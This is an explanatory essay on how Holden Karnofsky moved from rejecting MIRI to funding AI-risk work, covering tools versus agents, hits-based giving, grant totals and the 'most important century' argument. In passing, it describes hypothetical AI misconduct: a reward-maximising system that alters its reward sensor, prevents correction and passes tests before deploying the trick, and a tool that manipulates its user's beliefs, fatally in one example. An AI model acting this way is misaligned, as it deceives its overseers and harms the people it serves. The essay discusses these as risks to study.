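# Holden Karnofsky's influence on effective altruism's shift toward AI risk

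## Why did Karnofsky first reject the case for funding AI risk work, and what changed his mind?

Holden Karnofsky is an American philanthropy executive and an influential figure in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and act on the ways of doing the most good. In 2007 he and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell, a charity evaluator known for recommending global health charities backed by good evidence. Karnofsky put great weight on feedback loops, which involve trying something, seeing how it goes, adjusting and trying again. He thought most charities lacked them.

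In the same year, he met people, later part of effective altruism, who told him about AI risk, which here means the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes a global catastrophe through misuse, accident or loss of human control. They pointed him to Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute. MIRI worked on value alignment, the problem of making a powerful AI system pursue what people actually want. It was a small organisation. Its staff told GiveWell (2011) that it spent about $500,000 a year and had received $500,000 to $700,000 in the past year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Donors repeatedly asked GiveWell whether MIRI deserved their money.

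### The critique of 2012

In *Singularity Summit* (2010), a GiveWell blog post, Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject, but that MIRI was not a strong opportunity for a donor. He made his full argument in May 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, where he explained to readers of Less Wrong, the forum where many of MIRI's supporters gathered, why GiveWell did not plan to recommend MIRI. GiveWell stood behind that conclusion, but Karnofsky took sole responsibility for the arguments.

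He began by restating MIRI's case. Within 20 to 100 years, someone may build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. It will probably act to maximise a utility function, a score that ranks possible states of the world, and humans will be unable to stop it. The things humans value are a tiny part of what is possible, so the function will lead to disaster unless someone chooses it with great care. Someone therefore has to work out what a "Friendly" function looks like before AGI arrives.

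In his first objection, Karnofsky granted MIRI nearly all of this. Even if it built the machine, wrote what it believed was an airtight proof that the goal was Friendly, and had 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check the proof, he put the chance of catastrophe above 90 percent once somebody switched the machine on. He admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. As an illustration, he cited a comment by Wei Dai on Less Wrong that cryptographers, after decades of practice, still produce security proofs that turn out to be wrong or to prove the wrong thing. Karnofsky added that the programmers might encode exactly the values they had in mind and find that those values were catastrophic, or that the machine's model of the world might contain a flaw that showed only after it had changed its surroundings a great deal. His objection rested on a general view that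 complex plans usually fail without feedback, and MIRI's plan was on the largest possible scale and allowed no trial run.

He also believed that a safer design existed and that MIRI had ignored it. Google Maps considers many routes, scores each for distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. If the user dislikes the route, the user changes a setting and looks again. Karnofsky called software of this sort a tool, and software that acts on its own answer an agent. He compared the instructions underneath:

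- **Tool AI:** (1) work out which action A scores highest on some measure P, given a fixed set of data D; (2) show the user A, the effects to expect along the way, and other actions that also score well.
- **Agent AI:** (1) make the same calculation; (2) carry out A.

Nothing in the tool version rewards the program for misleading its user. Programmers can leave out the execution step as long as they can separate it from the calculation, which Karnofsky thought was possible in practically all existing software. A tool AGI could even help people solve the problem of Friendliness, and let them test a proposed utility function before giving it to an agent. He concluded that MIRI's work would most likely have no effect, but that if it had one, it would raise the danger by encouraging people to build agents.

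The Google Maps idea dated from the year before, when Karnofsky debated it with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major MIRI donor. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) sketches the idea in code that goes through every possible action, predicts and scores each outcome, and reports the best action. Karnofsky thought that only the prediction step went beyond what people and computers could already do. Tallinn answered that anybody could attach a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried the tool for the best next action and carried it out. His example was a script that keeps querying it for the data to send across the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere.

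Karnofsky thought a greedy or malicious owner could use the tool to develop superweapons and take over the world. But he argued that such an owner would have no use for research on Friendliness, so this danger gave donors no reason to fund that research. Others expected a race for power to push developers towards agents. In 2012 he gave them much the same answer, that the world needed security measures against reckless programmers rather than Friendliness research.

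His remaining objection was that MIRI's theory would matter only if several assumptions held. AGI had to arrive in a sudden jump. If specialised programs improved step by step instead, they might change the world, or people's understanding of AI, so much that earlier theory became useless. Friendliness also had to be separate from intelligence, but in practice programmers often judged a system intelligent when it did what they wanted. Karnofsky thought there was a more than 90 percent chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or nonsensical. He had told Tallinn that MIRI's work was like designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

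About half of the post dealt with MIRI as an organisation. Karnofsky had read a very large part of its public writing and found no clear answer to his objections. He saw no impressive endorsements, no achievements to support its staff's apparent belief in their own superior rationality, and little output on the theory that MIRI called crucial. MIRI had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its budget for the year was $541,080. He concluded that withholding money from MIRI would probably serve its mission better than donating.

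Supporters often told him that, given the stakes, even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. He called this a form of Pascal's Mugging, Yudkowsky's name for arguments in which an enormous imagined payoff makes up for a probability that nobody can estimate. Yudkowsky rejected such arguments too. Karnofsky did not object to small probabilities themselves. In the comments on the 2010 GiveWell post, he had written that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the number.

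In his 2012 post, Karnofsky rejected MIRI and its particular arguments, but he did not dismiss AI risk altogether. He called the reduction of existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction) a fairly promising area for philanthropy and announced that GiveWell would look into it. This was a change from August 2010, when he doubted that any of the many projects he had heard of would noticeably improve humanity's chances of survival. He also wrote that if the only open questions were how soon AGI would come, how powerful it would be and whether it would attack, he would find MIRI's case strong enough to warrant investment.

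### MIRI's replies

Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director since November 2011, read a draft of Karnofsky's post. He thought its complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or incorrect but unanswered in MIRI's writing. In the comments under the post, he listed recent improvements, including a strategic plan, a donor database and several people to monitor the bank accounts, and said that lack of money had not been the obstacle to many of them. In a longer reply that July, he argued that AI would not remain limited to tools because agents are more powerful. Even if the first six teams were careful, a seventh could build an agent and destroy the world. He also explained that MIRI had published so little theory because a research team would need a few million dollars a year and exceptional mathematicians, and MIRI first had to build a community that could supply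 both.

In June, Yudkowsky had criticized the idea of tool AI itself. He pointed out that a planner for open-ended problems can't score every possible action, so it has to search selectively. To beat humanity at hard problems, it also has to invent its own methods. Computer scientists needed decades of research, and new programs written for the purpose, to find a way of solving any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. A machine that could do better would be doing original research, which is very different from picking a route on a map.

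Yudkowsky also worried about the reporting step. If the tool recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that it will cure cancer, the user cannot check the prediction. If the programmers then tell the system to prefer plans that the user will understand or approve of, they give it the goal of producing a certain state in the user's mind, and a strong optimiser may reach that goal by bad means. In an example he took from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program announces that death is certain. The patient despairs and dies, which eliminates the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky disputed the history too, pointing out that programs already reallocate memory, steady skidding cars and trade shares in microseconds without asking anyone. He said people overlook these programs because they mainly notice software that communicates with them. He thought either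 design required the same specialists, people who could see what a piece of mathematics would do in the world. As for the 90 percent, he asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that every careful person would miss something, when human values are complicated but not infinitely so.

Karnofsky replied that some of his criticisms were weaker if MIRI's mission was that broad, but that a broader mission also required more evidence that MIRI was good at it.

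Developers have not been content with tools, contrary to what Karnofsky expected. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other work, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Earlier chatbots were rather like the tools he described, since they answered questions and left the user to act. Developers then turned them into agents by having a program carry out the steps the model proposed, which is close to the wrapper that Tallinn described. This does not settle whether tools would have been safer.

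### What changed between 2012 and 2016

By 2016 Karnofsky was helping to run Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell and got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna through their foundation, Good Ventures. Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, described how he went from sceptic to advocate of AI risk work, and called this change a major factor in Open Philanthropy's taking on the work. He gave a longer account in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, which he presented as a personal document. The explanation that follows is therefore his own, and he gave it after he had changed his mind.

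The silence of experts had always mattered more to Karnofsky than the tool argument. From 2007 on he felt unqualified to judge MIRI's ideas, and he assumed that any topic so important must have experts. Since they did not endorse MIRI, he thought they probably had strong counterarguments they had not bothered to write down. In 2011 he noticed that MIRI's supporters could not explain to his satisfaction why AI would take the form of an agent, while friends in technical jobs often found the idea of AI as a tool intuitive. He came to suspect that this was the missing counterargument, so his 2012 post was partly a guess at what computer scientists were thinking.

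In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's topics, or afraid of looking unserious, and had no particular reasons for dismissing the risk. In January 2014 his team opened a preliminary investigation. *Conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), the transcript of a debate that same month, shows Karnofsky about half persuaded. He called existential risks "a great opportunity" with far too little funding. When Yudkowsky asked how much money he would need to control before he tried to fund work on bioterror, nanotechnology and AI, Karnofsky said it was less than Good Ventures had. But he still complained about supporters who argued from "even a chance", and he thought MIRI was too confident in its picture of the future.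 He said that people who simply did good things had a better record than people with long-range plans.

Karnofsky described the reception of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on the dangers of advanced AI by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, as the most dramatic update to his views. He had skimmed the book before publication, found it close to what MIRI had been arguing without much success, and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it drew much favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that there was a value alignment problem. The published criticisms did not persuade Karnofsky, and none he saw used anything like his distinction between tools and agents. Friends in the field also told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

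In early 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with such risks, held a conference in Puerto Rico. Reports from the meeting convinced Karnofsky that there were no strong hidden counterarguments, though he thought the open letter that followed was too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom. Three years earlier he had judged MIRI less favorably because experts would not vouch for it. He now believed that no academic field had expertise on AI risk, and that nobody he knew of had clearly thought harder about it than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

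Developments in AI also weakened the tool argument. In his 2011 emails to Tallinn, Karnofsky had doubted that a general intelligence could learn by trial and error, because that seemed to require a perfect simulation of the entire world. He expected people to understand intelligence first and then write the algorithm. Deep learning, which trains layered neural networks on data, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful actions, suggested that AI could advance without that understanding. By 2016 he thought that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. He also thought that both methods made it extremely hard to see how a system arrives at its answers, while the safety of a tool depends on a user who can inspect its reasoning. He did not abandon the tool approach, but he saw a greater risk that it would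 prove infeasible.

His opinion of the effective altruism community rose over the same years. He had found its members interesting and ambitious but short on accomplishments, and he distrusted their habit of drawing very unusual conclusions from a few pages of logic. As he got to know them better, he found that key staff at MIRI and at Bostrom's institute in Oxford argued for substantial probabilities, at least 1 or 10 percent, and seldom argued that "even a chance" was enough. Carl Shulman, one of the people who had first told him about AI risk, impressed him by reading widely and critically. Open Philanthropy's own research repeatedly led it to causes that the community already favoured, such as farm animal welfare and pandemic preparedness. MIRI had also become better run.

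A weaker attachment to feedback loops underlay both changes. GiveWell had been moving in that direction for some time, and had already set out options for keeping or relaxing its demand for proven programmes in a 2012 board paper. Karnofsky's team then studied 100 claimed successes in the history of philanthropy, and he was surprised by how many looked real, had little feedback along the way and ended close to the original plan. Bell Labs and DARPA, the US defence research agency, seemed to him to have produced great value with little competition or accountability. Jeremy Bentham, reasoning from simple principles, had reached views on slavery, women's rights and homosexuality that later generations came to share. Karnofsky still considered feedback very valuable and thought effective altruists gave it too little weight, but he no longer thought it necessary. This allowed for hits-based giving,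 which means funding many likely failures for the sake of a few very large successes, and for the 2016 decision to make AI risk a priority.

In the longer Open Philanthropy document, Karnofsky considered whether he had been at fault, meaning that he could easily have changed his mind sooner, or had clung to his views out of stubbornness, bad logic or a wish to avoid low-status company. He did not feel that he had been. He had talked at length with the other side, understood their basic reasoning, and changed his mind when he made new observations. He acknowledged that others had become better informed with similar effort, and that his new views might be as flawed as the old ones. He resolved to spend more time on strange but important ideas, and to treat a lack of expert endorsement as weaker evidence against them.

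### How far the evidence carries

Karnofsky's observations between 2013 and 2015 mainly help explain why AI researchers had kept quiet. If many of them had held a strong rebuttal all along, some would surely have offered it once Bostrom's book became famous. So the conclusion that they had mostly not engaged with the arguments seems sound, even if it rests partly on secondhand impressions from friends in one city.

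It does much less to show that the risk is real. Researchers who have never considered a question will be silent about it whether the worry is right or wrong, so their silence is not evidence for or against MIRI's position. Poor rebuttals are similarly weak evidence, because people who are new to a subject tend to argue badly on either side of it. That leaves the direct argument, on which Karnofsky's view changed less than his change of position suggests. By his own account, he accepted in 2007 that extremely powerful AI was possible and that there was no particular reason to expect it to share human values. He had discounted that argument out of deference to imagined experts.

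Karnofsky's deference to computer scientists was odd from the start. *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* quotes his own conclusion that he and Tallinn, in their 2011 exchange, disagreed more about philosophy and how people would use AI than about computer science. If so, the silence of computer scientists should have carried little weight with him.

Karnofsky was also less careful with the distinction between tools and agents. Because no researcher raised it against Bostrom, he thought it less likely to matter at all. Their silence was fair evidence about the experts' private reasons, which evidently did not include this distinction. But when he also took it as evidence about whether tools are safer than agents, he repeated the mistake he had just given up, of reading meaning into the silence of people who had not thought about the question. Deep learning and Yudkowsky's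 reply both gave him far better reasons for doubt.

Karnofsky may have counted some of the evidence twice. AI risk was one of the main reasons he came to respect the effective altruism community, and that respect made him more willing to believe its arguments about AI risk. He acknowledged that his changes of mind had driven one another. This isn't wrong in principle, but it can make a modest amount of evidence seem stronger than it is.

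Karnofsky himself named his social circle as a real but relatively minor factor. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute before joining Open Philanthropy and who exposed him to other people's views. His other housemates kept more distance from the community, and he saw little of its members outside work. His circle's influence is hard to isolate because moving to San Francisco brought him closer to AI researchers and effective altruists at the same time. But he had known such people since 2007 without changing his mind. Beckstead had pressed him on existential risk in the comments on the 2010 blog post and had read a draft of the 2012 critique. Karnofsky had also wrongly predicted the reception of *Superintelligence*, which took place largely outside his circle.

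The people around Karnofsky could more easily have influenced his softer judgements, such as which critics he found compelling and who he believed had thought hard, and his own account of his motives is weak evidence on these. He had once tried to become more like people with solid conventional achievements, and expected closer study to move him towards their opinions. When it moved him towards the effective altruists instead, he decided that successful people were often too busy to think carefully about such topics. He may well have been right, but he had also given up the outside check most likely to warn him if his new friends were wrong.

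## How did hits-based giving help move money and people toward AI?

In an April 2016 essay, Karnofsky argued for hits-based giving, which he compared to venture capital. He wrote that Open Philanthropy would support work that was more than 90 percent likely to fail if its expected value was high enough. Expected value is the average good a project would do across its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

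Karnofsky's example compares two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths, while the other has a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. He counted them as equally promising because 10 percent of 5,000 is 500. The example still appears in *Hits-Based Giving*, Coefficient Giving's current version of the essay (Open Philanthropy took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025).

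The arithmetic alone doesn't favor the risky grant, but Karnofsky had other reasons to expect that risky projects would often do more good. Philanthropists don't answer to voters or shareholders, so they can back ideas that governments and companies avoid. Some past donors had done so with huge results. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving a billion lives, and Katharine McCormick paid for almost all of the early work that led to the contraceptive pill.

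Karnofsky then went through the usual rules of careful giving and asked whether each would have ruled out successes of that size. On this ground he gave up:

- strong evidence before a grant, because ideas with good evidence usually have funders already
- a high probability of success
- deference to experts and conventional wisdom, although he thought it a bad sign if no expert at all agreed
- the avoidance of controversy
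- a full public justification, because staff might shy away from good grants that were hard to explain
- strict avoidance of conflicts of interest and echo chambers

On the last point, Karnofsky wrote that if he asked friends not to advise him or apply for money, he would lose some of the opinions he valued most.

He kept several safeguards. Staff had to disclose relevant relationships to whoever made the decision, look for the best counterarguments, and consult colleagues who had no such ties. They also had to judge how important, neglected and tractable a problem was, and consider both the best and worst plausible outcomes. He wanted them to know a field deeply, or to trust someone who did, and to hesitate where another funder seemed a better fit. He and Cari Tuna both had to approve each grant. He also ruled out deception and other breaches of ordinary ethics, because he believed people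 sure of their unusual ideas had done great harm that way.

Most of these safeguards rely on insiders to check themselves, whereas evidence, expert agreement and independence are outside checks. Karnofsky saw this difficulty and expected outsiders to find Open Philanthropy overconfident and badly informed. He accepted a real risk that they would be right.

### Telling a good long shot from a bad one

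Karnofsky chose his historical examples because they had succeeded, so they can't show how often such bets succeed. Peter Wildeford raised this problem in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* (2016), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, though he found the method quite plausible. He argued that if a funder can't tell which projects will succeed, hits-based giving amounts to giving at random, and does about as much good as the average project in a field. That may be less than the best-known poverty charities do.

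Wildeford offered $1,500, and later $2,000, to anyone who would measure the hits. By March 2017 he and a colleague planned to compare ten of the twenty largest funders of foreign aid from 1975 to 2000, five that relied on hits and five that relied on evidence. A researcher would choose the funders and four large grants from each, and Wildeford and his colleague would rate the forty grants without knowing who had made them. In August he reported that there was too little data. Most of the biggest foundations had no public digital records, and the records that did exist typically began after 2000.

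Even with good records, ten failed grants in a row are only weak evidence that a funder has misjudged the odds. If each grant has a 10 percent chance of success, there is about a 35 percent chance that all ten will fail. If the true chance of success is only 5 percent, the grants are worth half as much, and the chance of ten failures is about 60 percent.

Open Philanthropy has tested a smaller part of its judgement, the forecasts that staff can attach when they propose a grant. A forecast might give a 70 percent chance that the grantee will have staff in two more countries by a certain date. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) analysed the 743 forecasts that staff had by then marked true or false. He used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Staff scored 0.217, where 0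 is perfect and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25.

Staff gave probabilities that were mostly about right on average, but they were much worse at separating events that would happen from those that would not. They scored 0.037 out of a possible 0.25 on this second skill, called resolution. The forecasts mostly concerned the next three years, and the person who made a forecast usually scored it too. We can't tell from these forecasts whether any grant was a hit. Still, hits-based giving depends on seeing promise that others miss, and one would hope for better resolution from people who can do that. Prieto noted in their defence that staff wrote most forecasts in seconds or minutes.

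Coefficient Giving publishes examples of its own hits and misses. The hits include David Baker's protein design laboratory, which it began to fund on a large scale in 2017, seven years before Baker shared a Nobel Prize, and campaigns that persuaded more than 2,700 companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The misses include research on gene drives against malaria, which has not yet saved lives, and lobbying for pandemic preparedness, most of which failed to win the money it sought. These are real results, and the organisation deserves some credit for naming failures. But it picked the examples itself, did not say how many grants came to nothing, and included no grant on AI risk. It also suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and sees this as a practical reason to favour safer projects in some cases.

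### AI as a long shot

In May 2016, Karnofsky applied hits-based giving to AI in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. His argument focused on transformative AI, which he defined roughly as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition is based on AI's effects, so it doesn't require a machine that thinks like a person. He was moderately confident that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was at least 10 percent, and much more confident that it was at least 1 percent.

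If he was right, the problem was extremely important. Terrorists or authoritarian rulers might misuse the technologies such AI made possible, or a powerful system might pursue a badly specified goal in ways its makers had not foreseen. Karnofsky expected AI to do more good than harm, and his rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely. He gave less weight to job losses, which he thought would come gradually, do less extreme damage and attract more attention from others.

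The problem also looked neglected. A few organisations worked on it, most of them connected to effective altruism, and few of their staff had much experience in mainstream AI research. Elon Musk had paid for most of an earlier grant programme but had since turned to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale.

Karnofsky's greatest doubt had long been about tractability. He used to think AI would change so much before it became transformative that early technical work would be useless. That concern mattered less if there was a real chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and conversations with researchers had convinced him that some problems could already be worked on. One such problem concerns systems that learn by maximising a reward. A program that plays Atari games can raise its reward only by playing better. A more capable system,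 acting in the real world, might instead alter the sensor that reports the reward and then stop anyone from changing it back. It might also pass every test beforehand, because it would learn how to do this only once it knew enough about the world.

Karnofsky was betting senior staff time more than money. Open Philanthropy had less senior staff time to spare, and he saw few projects ready for a grant. He promised a formal review after about a year.

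He also listed reservations, including that his closest advisers and the effective altruism community might have formed an echo chamber. Publicity could encourage crude media stories and premature regulation. AI companies might do all the necessary work themselves, accidents might prove easy to prevent, and planning for such a distant technology might be futile. To hear other views, his team approached 35 AI researchers and spoke with 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, but a few prominent researchers they suspected were sceptical declined to talk, and most of the others had given the subject little thought. The conversations gave a fair indication of whether the field would resist the programme, but little evidence about its merits.

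The argument is weakest in the steps after Karnofsky's 10 percent estimate, which covers only the arrival of transformative AI. A grant prevents a catastrophe only if that AI arrives, if it would otherwise lead to disaster, and if the grant makes the difference. In 2012 he had rejected arguments based on an enormous payoff whose probability nobody could estimate, and in 2016 it was still very hard to estimate the chance that any particular grant would avert disaster. He answered that he mainly wanted more people with strong technical backgrounds to work on the problem, which would be useful even if the first projects failed. This aim is sensible and more modest, but it makes the field's growth the easiest result to measure, and the field could grow without making AI any safer.

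Hits-based giving removed GiveWell's main objections to speculative work, and Karnofsky's views on the timing and stakes of AI then made AI a higher priority. The method did not favor AI by itself, since Open Philanthropy also used it to fund housing reform and farm animal welfare.

### Where the money went

Apart from $30 million for OpenAI in 2017, the first AI grants were modest. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced in August that it had received a five-year grant of $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy to launch at UC Berkeley under Stuart Russell. Open Philanthropy hoped an academic centre would help establish AI safety as a research field and make it easier for researchers to enter.

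Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, despite strong reservations about its research, and another $3.75 million over three years in October 2017. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* explains the larger grant. An outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. The views of its other technical advisers still left Open Philanthropy sceptical on balance, but it made the grant because it now had better grounds to think that MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. GiveWell in 2012 would hardly have accepted that reason. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a further $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020.

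In 2019 Open Philanthropy also gave $55 million to help launch Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre in Washington. By about the end of 2023, Open Philanthropy had given about $336 million to AI safety, roughly 12 percent of all its grants.

The steep growth came later. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) gives yearly totals for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and supporting new people). Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives lower figures, which cover only technical safety research.

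| Year | Technical safety research | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $46 million | $168 million |
| 2025 | $157 million | $351 million |
| 2026 | not published | over $1 billion expected |

Other published counts are even lower. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* gives only $28 million for 2024, but it was compiled before the year ended and covers only technical grants in the public database. That database generally omits money from donors other than Good Ventures, according to *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025). The totals in the table are also commitments, and some cover several years. For example, Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Actual spending in 2026 may therefore be well below $1 billion.

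Karnofsky had left before AI safety grants increased in 2025 and 2026. Alexander Berger, who now runs Coefficient Giving, worked mostly on global health and American policy and at first doubted that AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed. He thought technical safety spending in 2024 had been too slow, partly because senior staff were hard to hire and partly because earlier technical grants had produced disappointing results. Those results are some of the most direct evidence of how the early bets turned out. Berger still considered Karnofsky's 2016 forecast and the investment in the field that followed very prescient. By 2025 AI systems had become capable enough for researchers to test predicted dangers experimentally, and Coefficient Giving more than tripled its technical safety grants. In 2026 it expected transformative AI sooner than it had before and expected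 new donors to enter the field.

These were responses to events that Karnofsky did not cause, but his early investment in staff may still have mattered. In 2026 Coefficient Giving said a shortage of staff time was the main limit on its growth, and it credited several colleagues who had worked on these risks for years, including Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI. An organisation that had waited until 2023 to hire such people would probably have struggled to spend these sums well. It is impossible to tell from the totals how much smaller they would have been without the early hires.

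AI did not simply displace global health. In 2024 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) directed $87 million to charities that GiveWell recommended, about half of what it committed to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. It set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, then announced in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) that it would give $1 billion instead. This part of its global health work alone will therefore receive about as much as AI in 2026. Its largest grant ever was $212 million towards a joint $276 million for malaria nets. The organisation calls the 2026 increase a one-off surge and attributes it mostly to the money it expects from Good Ventures and other donors. A smaller reason is that poor countries may need less aid later if AI makes the world much richer, which favours spending the health money now.

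### Where the people came from

Karnofsky's 2016 plans included fellowships for people who understood both AI research and its risks. Open Philanthropy also became a major funder of the effective altruism community, including the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports local groups, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. The team responsible for this funding later paid for online courses, mentoring and help with career changes.

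The best-known training programme is MATS, which pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with mentors. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to its forerunner, a side project of some students connected with a Stanford group. MATS began with a cohort of five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It had grown by May 2024, when Open Philanthropy gave it $2.4 million through the grant *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*. It now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people. According to Coefficient Giving, MATS reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

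A small, speculative grant did help produce something large here, as Karnofsky had hoped. The 80 percent figure is harder to interpret because MATS admits only 4 to 7 percent of applicants, and people that able and determined might have entered the field without it. A better test would compare those admitted with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

In 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people who were doing, or seemed likely to do, work on humanity's long-term future, and asked what had led them to it. Many credited 80,000 Hours. Such answers help a funder decide which programmes to support, and they suggest that Open Philanthropy's community grants reached the right people. But Open Philanthropy chose whom to survey with help from people in its own network, and respondents can only guess what they would have done otherwise. Someone who came to AI safety through a careers website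 may also not have known who paid for it, so the answers mostly don't show Karnofsky's part.

The Effective Altruism Survey reaches more of the movement. In 2015, global health and poverty was clearly the top cause. In the 2022 survey, global poverty and AI risk had the highest ratings, with biosecurity close behind (Jamie E and David_Moss, 2024, *EA Survey*). The latest survey, in 2024, had roughly 1,850 respondents (Ballan, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*). Ratings of AI risk have risen steadily since the survey first included it, and only the ratings of AI risk and animal welfare have risen since 2022.

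The trend is clear, but the surveys are voluntary and different people answer each year. Some of the rise may come from members who changed their minds, and some from newcomers who joined because the movement already cared about AI. In a 2023 follow-up survey, almost a third of respondents thought they would probably not have got involved if the community had largely ignored the causes that interested them most. Grants for AI safety could therefore have raised the ratings by attracting newcomers, without changing any existing member's mind. The rise also continued after Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy, while AI itself was improving quickly, so its timing does little to distinguish his influence from the technology's.

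## What do the most important century, PASTA and nearcasting claim?

Some years before 2021, Karnofsky and a few colleagues began to suspect that AI could make this the most important century in human history. They put the idea to AI researchers and economists, but couldn't state it precisely enough for anyone to refute it. Open Philanthropy's researchers then wrote long technical reports on the main parts of the case, and outside experts reviewed most of them. In 2021 Karnofsky turned the results into "The Most Important Century", a series of posts on his blog, Cold Takes.

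Cold Takes' summary page, *The "most important century" blog post series*, credits most of the series' ideas to those reports and to years of discussion with effective altruists and others, above all Carl Shulman, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. Karnofsky's contribution was to combine the ideas into one argument that people without technical training could follow and criticise.

### Why this century

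Karnofsky's argument starts from the claim that a civilisation with enough technology could spread through the galaxy and last for a very long time. Many people accept this but expect it to take another 1,000 or 10,000 years. Karnofsky replied that our era is unusual on almost any timetable. Even if the expansion began 100,000 years from now, he argued, we would still be living just before a nearly lifeless galaxy filled up, and would be among the first people who will ever exist.

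In *All possible views about humanity's future are wild* (2021), Karnofsky wrote that the strangeness of such claims was probably the biggest reason he had doubted them for years. His 2016 account had attributed his doubts mainly to the silence of experts. He still needed another reason to single out this century, because an era of 100,000 years contains 1,000 centuries.

He found it in economic growth. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, supposed that the world economy keeps growing by 2 percent a year, which doubles it about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be larger by a factor of

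1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10^70.

The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time without going much faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support at least three economies the size of today's. Some readers objected that creativity could keep improving life without using more material. Karnofsky thought this imaginable, but only after a transformation far greater than any in history.

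The economy has grown by a few percent a year for only a couple of centuries, and Karnofsky saw three ways this could end: a slowdown into stagnation, a collapse caused by a catastrophe, or an acceleration until growth reached physical limits. If the economy doubled every year, it would reach those limits within about 250 years.

The arithmetic doesn't show which of the three is most likely. Robin Hanson, an economist, had made a similar calculation earlier, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* uses it to argue that growth will fall to nearly zero. Karnofsky thought an explosion more likely than stagnation because growth has sped up over thousands of years. His Open Philanthropy colleague David Roodman had fitted a curve to that history, and the curve reached infinity this century. Nobody expects infinite growth, and Karnofsky acknowledged that people still disagreed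 about whether Roodman had chosen the right kind of curve.

William MacAskill, a philosopher and a co-founder of effective altruism, had already questioned this kind of conclusion in a 2019 essay, *Are We Living at the Most Influential Time in History?* If humanity lasts for a million centuries and we know nothing else, the chance that ours is the most influential is one in a million. Clever arguments often turn out to be wrong, so MacAskill doubted that they could outweigh such a low starting probability. He also expected later generations to know more and so be better placed to do good.

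Karnofsky replied that growth at today's rate can last for only about 82 more centuries, so this one will probably be among the 80 or so fastest-growing in all of history. If the most influential century is also one of the fast-growing ones, the starting odds are nearer 1 in 80, and good evidence about AI could overcome them. That is a fair reply, but it assumes that the most influential century is a fast-growing one, and people could still make the decisive choices in some slow-growing century long after the boom.

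MacAskill's point about knowledge is harder to answer. High stakes make a century important, but they don't give the people living in it much influence unless they know what to do. Karnofsky partly agreed, writing that many actions might make things better or worse and that he felt unqualified to say which. So he ended the series with a "call to vigilance", asking readers to do what was robustly good and otherwise prepare to act later.

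### PASTA and the return of an old loop

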